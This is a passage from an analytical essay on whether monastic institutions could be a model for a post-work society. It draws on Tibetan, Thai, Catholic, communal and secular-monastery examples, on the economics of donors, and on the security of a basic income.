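Jansen (2014), in *Selection at the Gate*, disputes the common belief that any Tibetan male could become a monk. The written guidelines of various monasteries excluded people because of their origin, poverty or social group. These guidelines cover some 800 years and a large region, so practice must have varied. But rules that kept out a blacksmith's son did not select boys suited to contemplation, and Goldstein says the monasteries made no attempt to do so.

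The monasteries adapted their standards to the boys they took in. They expelled monks only for murder or for sex with women, and monks did not have to pass examinations to stay. Only about a tenth of the roughly 10,000 monks at Drepung, near Lhasa, followed the formal course of study, and some of the rest could barely read. Many monks also had to earn part of their living as tailors, traders, servants or seasonal farm workers, so for many, mass monasticism was not a life without paid work. Goldstein notes that some older monks had sexual relations with boys in their care, and that the large monasteries widely tolerated sex between males if it stopped short of penetration. Placing children in the homes of older monks and making it hard for them to leave creates an obvious potential for abuse.

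Attempts to raise standards met resistance. Gomang, one of Drepung's four colleges, had more than 4,000 monks, but only 100 to 200 were actively studying. In 1958 its abbot tried to encourage the others by paying monks' salaries in the park where the scholars held debates. Monks would only have to sit through some prayers before collecting their money, without having to study or debate. Even so, a mob dragged three of the reformers out of a meeting, tied them to pillars and beat them. The government freed them, but it did not enforce the new rule.

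Adult monks had the right to leave, but they had lost any claim to the family farm. If they left, they once again owed labour to their lord, and other people looked down on them. If they stayed, they kept their status, since Tibetans believed that even a bad monk was superior to a layman.

The evidence from Tibet is therefore mixed. Its monasteries housed a large part of the male population and gave all of these men standing, including those with no interest in religion. The monasteries did much less to instill discipline or a common purpose beyond attending prayers. The monks' high status also depended on comparison with a lay majority, so it would be harder to reproduce if most of a society lived this way.

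### Monks for a season

Thailand offers a gentler way to involve people without a lifelong calling. Only about 1–2% of Thai males are monks at any one time, according to Goldstein, and most do not stay for life. But many more men ordain at some point, traditionally for a single rainy season of about three months. A young man often does this before he marries, partly to earn merit for his parents.

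Thai monks can leave without disgrace, so they don't face the pressure that kept unwilling monks in Tibetan monasteries. A man who gives up his robes after one season has done what he set out to do, and his time as a monk may improve his standing. A post-work society could copy this custom much more easily than lifelong vows. A few months of training might teach people habits they can use later, but they would still need something to do for the rest of their lives.

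### The decline in Catholic vocations

Few Catholics now choose a life under vows. The world had 1.42 billion Catholics in 2024, according to Catholic Culture's *Number of Catholics rose to 1.42 billion in 2024*. Fewer than 600,000 women belong to religious orders, roughly one Catholic woman in 1,200, and many of them teach or nurse rather than live in a cloister. Fátima Missionária's *Católicos aumentam em todo o mundo* (2026) reports that the number of women in orders is still falling, although the Church gained nearly 17 million members in a year.

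The decline was sudden in the United States, which had about 180,000 Catholic sisters in 1965, the year the Second Vatican Council ended, and about 80,000 in 2000. In *Catholic Religious Vocations* (2000), the sociologists Rodney Stark and Roger Finke blamed the council. The Church had long treated religious life as a higher state than marriage, but the council taught that all Catholics are equally called to holiness. Stark and Finke argued that sisters still had to give up marriage, property and independence but no longer gained a special spiritual standing in return. They cited the timing of the decline and evidence that more traditional orders were better at attracting recruits.

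Other sociologists, including Helen Rose Ebaugh, put more weight on women's growing opportunities. Before the 1960s, a convent was one of the few places where a Catholic woman could get a higher education or run a school or hospital. Once she could do these things without vows, she had less reason to enter. Stark and Finke objected that men's orders declined as well, and the number of American religious brothers did fall by more than half between 1965 and 2000. But the council coincided with large changes in attitudes to sex, marriage and authority, which affected men and women. The council alone also does not easily explain the decline in Poland. *Health Attitudes of Women Living in Religious Communities* reports that the number of women in consecrated life there fell by a third after 2000, more than three decades after the council ended.

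Both explanations give reason to doubt that monastic life could spread. If Stark and Finke are right, people accept its sacrifices partly because it sets them apart, which a way of life meant for everyone cannot do. If Ebaugh is right, many sisters entered convents for opportunities that later became available elsewhere. AI might partly reverse this trend by removing the careers that drew people away, but if machines did the teaching and nursing, convents could not offer that work either.

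### Whether adults can learn to live this way

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What Will We Do?*, argues that free time alone will not make people contemplative. It uses the medieval monk as an example of a life organised around prayer and study, and says people need to develop the capacity for such a life early. Aristotle thought that leisure, meaning worthwhile free activity, required education and practice within a community. The essay also cites modern evidence that attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the variation in adults' reading forty years later. It concludes that the adults AI will displace over the next twenty years are "already formed", and that new institutions should concentrate on children.

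The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Even if early attitudes explain a third of the variation in reading, two-thirds remains unexplained, and reading is only loosely related to contemplation. The essay also reports that the share of American adults who meditate rose significantly between 2002 and 2022, to 18.3%. It dismisses much of this as ten minutes with a smartphone app, but the increase at least shows that adults take up new practices.

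The novitiate is a more direct reply, because its purpose is to train adults. In the German registers that Schmitz and colleagues used, the average age at entry ranged from about 22 to 33, depending on the monks' generation and education, so these men learned to follow a monastic schedule as adults. But most of them had probably grown up in Catholic families and gone to Mass since childhood, so the novitiate may have built on earlier training. It is less clear that it would work for a 50-year-old accountant who had never prayed.

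Tibetan monks entered monasteries as children and lived among monks for years, yet most never took up serious study. This suggests that starting early isn't enough, and that motivation and good teaching matter at least as much as age. In a comment under the essay, its author admits that good teachers are scarce and that the training is hard to scale. One senior monk can look after the newcomers when a few men arrive each year, but a country with millions of displaced workers would quickly run out of experienced teachers.

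### Celibacy, obedience and lay communities

Some features of monastic life could not work for a whole society, even if everyone were willing. A society in which everyone was celibate would die out, so monasteries depend on outside families to raise their future members. Goldstein reports that about a quarter of Tibetan women between 20 and 40 were unmarried. He attributes this to a family system in which brothers often shared one wife and parents sent surplus sons away, some of them to monasteries.

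Obedience is also easier to justify for volunteers. A monk who promises to obey an abbot has usually lived in the monastery for years and knows what he is agreeing to. A government or company that placed unemployed people under similar authority would take away the control over their lives that Chan and colleagues consider essential to wellbeing.

Lay "new monastic" communities have tried to keep the shared life while relaxing these demands. In 2004 a group of mostly Protestant Christians met in Durham, North Carolina, and agreed on twelve marks of a new monasticism. The marks include living near one another under a common rule, sharing money, praying together and training newcomers through a process modelled on the novitiate. Married couples and their children can belong alongside celibate single people. The Iona Community, founded in Scotland in 1938, goes further by letting members live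 far apart. They follow a common rule of prayer and account to one another for how they use their time and money.

These groups show that families can adopt some monastic habits without entering a cloister. But the groups remain small, and most members joined out of strong religious conviction. Many also have ordinary jobs, which still provide much of their routine and income.

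## Whether it can work without shared faith or outside donors

The new lay communities relaxed the rules on marriage and the cloister, but most of their members still share a religion, and many people in a post-work society would not. A secular group could copy monasteries' rules, but this may achieve little if monasteries hold together because of their members' beliefs rather than the rules.

### Why costly demands can strengthen a group

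The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained the success of strict religious groups without assuming that their members have special motives. He treats a religion as a club whose members produce something together, such as worship or mutual help, and each member gains more when the others are committed. Some people will want to free-ride, enjoying these benefits while contributing little. A group cannot easily catch them, because nobody can measure how sincerely someone prays.

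Requiring sacrifices from members helps a group in two ways, even if the sacrifices produce nothing themselves. They screen out people who would contribute little, since someone who mainly wants free meals is unlikely to get up at 3:40 every morning to sing psalms. They also make life outside the group less rewarding, so those who join put more into the group, as when a monk who owns nothing and cannot marry has few other uses for his time.

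*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested this on anonymous players who shared no doctrine. Each player in a group of four received ten tokens. A player could keep a token, which was worth one experimental dollar, or give it to the group, which paid each of the four members 40 cents. Each player earned 16 dollars if everyone gave all their tokens and 10 if everyone kept them. But a player who kept all ten while the other three gave all of theirs earned 22, so a selfish player would never give.

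In another version, players chose to destroy from 5% to 45% of the value of the tokens they kept, and the researchers grouped them with others who made similar choices. Those who chose larger sacrifices gave more to their groups. They could expect to be better off on average, but with a greater risk of ending up worse off.

The payoffs also show when screening fails. A free-rider earns $5.50 from his own tokens in a group that destroys 45% of their value, compared with $9.50 in a group that destroys 5%. But if each of the other three members gives four more tokens in the stricter group, he gains $4.80 from them, which more than covers the $4 loss. A sacrifice therefore deters free-riders only if they lose more from it than they gain from the other members' larger contributions.

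This mechanism can work without religion, but it depends on deterring people who aren't committed. A community that gets its strength this way can't offer the same life to everyone who loses a job.

### Religious and secular communes

Nineteenth-century Americans founded hundreds of communes, some religious and others based on socialism or another secular philosophy. The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) compared 200 of them and found that, at every stage, religious communes were more likely to survive than secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973) studied 143 communes and found that 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones.

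Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then counted the demands that 83 better-documented communes made of their members, including fasts, limits on possessions, and rules about sex and contact with outsiders. Religious communes made more than twice as many demands as secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no significant difference to how long secular communes lasted.

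Iannaccone's theory alone does not predict that religious demands would work better than secular ones, because any strict demand should screen out free-riders, whatever its justification. Sosis suggests that religious demands work better because members regard them as sacred. A socialist who has to give up alcohol can ask whether this helps the commune, while a believer who thinks God requires it has less reason to ask. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge add that religious communes promise their main reward after death. Members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting it.

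New Harmony, Indiana, housed a religious commune and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a group of German Protestants who had adopted celibacy in 1807, built the town and sold it in 1825 to Robert Owen, a Welsh factory owner and social reformer. Owen's community broke up within about two years. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, and their society lasted until 1905.

But the two groups differed in more than religion. The Harmonists had emigrated together, spoke the same language and had already built two towns, while Owen admitted almost anyone who came. Religious and secular communes in the larger samples may also have differed in other ways, because nobody assigned people to them at random. Religion may have helped communes cooperate, or people who were already good at cooperating may have joined religious communes. Survival could also explain the demands, since a commune that lasts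 has more time to make rules and leaves more records of them. Few secular communes lasted long or demanded much, so a link between demands and survival would be hard to detect among them. Survival also doesn't show that members lived well, because a commune can last by making it hard to leave.

Evidence from modern communes is less favourable to religion. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 American communes listed in a 1995 directory. By 2000, 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the others were still active. After controlling for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, the study found no significant effect of religion on survival. Larger and older communes were more likely to survive, and those that owned all their land had about two and a half times the odds of surviving.

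This does not rule out an effect of religion. Missing data left only 233 communes in the main analysis. Religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of surviving, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. They were also older on average, and if religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect. The directory left out traditional monasteries, and many of the communes it included demanded much less of their members than monasteries do. Still, Bader and colleagues found that joining fees and compulsory income sharing, two fairly costly demands, did not significantly improve survival either.

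Israel's kibbutzim are the best evidence that a community can share work and property for generations without religion. Most are secular, and some are more than a century old. But their founders were strongly committed to Zionism and socialism, and the state supported them with land and cheap credit. Since a debt crisis in the 1980s, most kibbutzim have introduced unequal pay. Their history suggests that a shared cause can partly replace a shared faith, but perhaps for a shorter time.

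### Using religion as a tool

Even if faith does make communities last longer, a society may not be able to adopt it for that reason. Mike St. Thomas raises this problem in *The High Cost of How We Work*, a review in The Bulwark of Malesic's book about burnout. He criticizes Rod Dreher's 2017 book *The Benedict Option*, which urged Christians to withdraw into small communities and wait out a period of cultural decline. St. Thomas objects that this makes religion a means to something else, whereas "you go to the monastery to fix yourself". He praises Malesic for avoiding this mistake.

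The objection is strongest against founding monasteries to keep unemployed people busy. A monk gets up for Vigils because he thinks God deserves praise. A man who got up only because a study had linked Vigils to wellbeing would have little reason to continue on a morning when it made him feel worse. A senior monk asks whether a newcomer truly seeks God in order to identify people who come only for the benefits before they take vows.

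This objection is weaker against people who study monasteries without asking anyone to pretend to believe. A practice can have benefits that the people who follow it don't seek, and outsiders may be able to get some of those benefits another way. Malesic hopes that respect for human rights can limit work in secular society as prayer does in the monastery. St. Thomas doubts this. He thinks a basic income might help people find an identity apart from their jobs, but that they would still need an idea of what to do with their freedom.

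### Attempts at a secular monastery

Few groups have tried to run a monastery without a common religion. The Art Monastery Project has tried since 2007, according to its *Our Mission*. Two American artists, Betsy McCall and Christopher Fülling, wanted to apply monastic discipline and contemplation to making art. They looked at 25 monasteries in Italy, and from 2010 to 2012 their group lived in a former monastery in Labro, a hill town north-east of Rome. The community usually grew to between 15 and 25 people in summer. It welcomed people of any faith or none, and did not require celibacy or sobriety.

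The group left Labro after three years, spent part of 2013 in southern Italy, then moved its base to the United States and paused its programme. It later ran retreats and residencies in Colorado and Vermont. Money was a constant problem. Nathan Rosquist, a member, writes that the group never owned property or paid salaries. It performed in exchange for housing and lived on American donations, European Union grants, and income from a farm hotel and a wedding band. Sales of its own products brought in "literally tens of dollars". Long-term members had other income.

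The Art Monastery Project has lasted longer than many communes, but mostly as a series of temporary programmes. It has also moved closer to religion. It began as a secular organisation and now includes spiritual practice in its mission, according to Benevity's charity listing, *ART MONASTERY PROJECT*.

A shorter experiment came from the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason more accurately. *Dragon Army Retrospective* (Duncan, 2018) describes a house in Berkeley, California, where about ten people agreed to live under demanding common commitments for six months. The house had a charter, a commander and an expectation that each member would spend 20 hours a week on it, though it was not called a monastery. For about six weeks the members exercised together three times a week, and nobody missed a session except through illness or travel. They then dropped the sessions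 to try other things.

Discipline weakened after that. A member eventually asked whether the house had any standards, and Duncan, the commander, admitted that it did not. The penalty for breaking a commitment was some push-ups and a five-dollar donation, and the house had little else short of expulsion. Some members began to spend days away or shut in their rooms. Duncan gives the house a B- compared with an ordinary shared house of rationalists and a D- compared with its charter.

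Several of the changes Duncan recommends are already in the Rule of Benedict. He would have given more orders, kept a few fixed activities for the whole six months, shared more housework, and used a trial period so unsuited people could leave easily. This suggests the house failed partly because of poor design, which a secular group could correct. We can't tell from one house of volunteers whether better rules would have been enough, especially since nobody in Berkeley had promised to stay longer than six months, while most monks keep their timetable for decades.

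The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, or MAPLE, in Vermont is better known among rationalists because it trains people to respond to dangers such as advanced AI. It shows the risk of adapting monastic methods to a new purpose, but not whether a monastery can work without faith, because it is Buddhist. In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, someone who lived there for two years writes that the training traumatises almost everyone at least a little, though most people probably leave in about the same state as they arrived. They also think MAPLE makes dissent difficult and is unlikely to achieve its aim. This is one person's judgement, and they add that MAPLE is careful to obtain informed consent. But a group that thinks the world is at stake can easily persuade itself to demand too much of its members, and a new monastery has no older order to restrain it.

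MAPLE also charges its residents, whereas monasteries usually live on gifts from outside supporters. The Global Ecovillage Network's directory entry, *MAPLE*, lists monthly fees of $2,500, or $30,000 a year. People who had lost their jobs could pay that only if someone else gave them the money.

### What donors receive

Monks have traditionally offered lay donors religious benefits in return for material support. Theravada donors earn merit, which they can keep or dedicate to dead relatives. Buddhist texts compare the monastic community to a field in which gifts grow. A gift to a virtuous monk brings more merit than one to a careless monk, so donors have a reason to care whether monks keep their rules. In medieval Europe, landowners gave estates to monasteries in return for prayers for their own souls and those of their families, often in perpetuity. Most medieval Christians believed these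 prayers shortened the time a soul spent being purified in purgatory.

Monks can also refuse to take part in the exchange. The Vinaya allows them to turn their bowls upside down against a layperson who has seriously wronged the community, refusing that person's gifts. Monks in Myanmar did this to the ruling generals in September 2007, denying them a way to make merit. The army still raided monasteries and crushed the protests, but the boycott was a serious public rebuke because most of the country believed that merit mattered.

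How much donors have to give depends on how many monks there are. Suppose everyone eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, so a household of five eats 10,000. If each household gives away another 200, or 2% of what it eats, ten households can feed one monk. A monastery of 20 monks then needs 200 households, or 1,000 people.

Mass monasticism puts a much heavier burden on laypeople. Ryavec and Bowman's estimates for Central Tibet imply that monks and nuns made up about 12% of the population, or one for about every seven laypeople. Those laypeople would have had to give away almost 14% as much food as they ate, in addition to providing robes and buildings. If nine people in ten lived like monks, each remaining worker would have to feed nine others, which no society could have managed with hand tools and animals.

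The Cistercians tried to avoid depending on other people's work. The monks who founded the order at Cîteaux, in Burgundy, in 1098 refused to live on rents, tithes (a compulsory church tax on farm produce) or the labour of serfs. The Cistercians farmed their own land, and many of their abbeys became rich from wool. But they still needed benefactors to give them the land, and lay brothers, who had no vote in electing the abbot, did much of the farm work. When fewer men wanted to be lay brothers, the abbeys leased out more of their land and came to live on rents like other monasteries.

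AI would make it harder for a monastery to support itself by selling goods such as cheese or wool, because it has to compete with producers who use machines, unless buyers will pay extra for goods made by monks. But the people living there could still feed themselves from the land, even if their labour was worth little to anyone else.

### When rulers end the exchange

A monastery can rely on land and donors only while the government lets it keep them. In 845 the Chinese emperor Wuzong ordered most Buddhist monasteries to close. According to his edict, officials destroyed more than 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller temples and returned 260,500 monks and nuns to lay life, where they had to pay taxes. The state also took monastic land and melted down bronze statues and bells to make coins. Wuzong favoured Daoism, a rival religion, and his government needed money.

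The edict also argued on economic grounds that when a man does not farm, others go hungry, and that monks and nuns ate food and wore silk that other people had produced. Wuzong rejected the exchange itself because he did not think the country received anything worth having in return. He died in 846 and his successor relaxed the ban, but many monasteries never recovered.

In England, Henry VIII's government first surveyed the Church's income. An act of 1536 then closed monasteries with incomes below £200 a year, and by 1540 the Crown had taken the rest, bringing the total to about 800. It sold much of the land, often to gentry and merchants, who then had a strong interest in preventing the monks' return. During a large rebellion in the north in 1536, rebels called for the monasteries to be restored, and the king executed their leaders.

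Religious change made the closures easier to defend. Protestant reformers denied that purgatory existed, and if they were right, prayers for the dead achieved nothing. In 1547 Parliament used this argument when it closed the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say Mass for the dead. Families whose ancestors had given land in return for perpetual prayers lost those prayers.

### Basic income in place of donors

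A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. If automated production paid for it, nobody would have to work harder to support people without jobs, and Wuzong's complaint about hungry farmers would no longer apply. The ratio of nine dependants per worker would be harmless if machines grew the food.

The recipients would still depend on whoever controlled the machines, whether a government or a few companies. They might also have less to offer in return than monks had. Rulers have usually needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even poor people some power. A government that drew its income from automated companies and its security from automated weapons would need its people much less. Monks might be in a better position than most if Bostrom is right that people may still want human priests.

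Supporters of a basic income can reply that a legal right is safer than a gift. A monk has to keep the goodwill of his donors, while a citizen could go to court if the payment did not arrive. Everyone would receive it, so a politician who tried to cut it would face opposition from the whole electorate. The English closures partly support this reply. Many monks who surrendered their houses received a legal right to a pension, which the Crown went on paying for decades, although inflation reduced its value and payments sometimes came late. The friars, who had lived on alms and had little property to surrender, generally received no pension.

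But the monasteries had also held legal title to their land, in some cases for centuries, and Parliament changed the law. A more recent example is Alaska, which since 1982 has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, under a formula set by law. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half the money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about twice that. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017 because the constitution requires the legislature to approve the spending each year and allows the governor to veto it.

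Alaskans still receive a dividend, so their right to it has given them more security than a donor's promise would, but that security comes mainly from their votes. The Gulf subsidies that Chan and colleagues describe went to people with little say in government, who could do much less when the payments fell. A basic income would therefore be safest where recipients could remove the people who controlled it, and where that power did not depend on anyone needing their labour.

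Having more than one source of support would also help. A monk fed by ten households loses a tenth of his food if one stops giving, and he can collect alms on another street. People who all depend on a single government fund would lose their income on the same day if it stopped paying. Citizens could spread the risk by owning land or shares in automated companies directly, through many separate funds. Even this would not protect them from a determined government, since Henry VIII took about 800 separately owned monasteries in four years.
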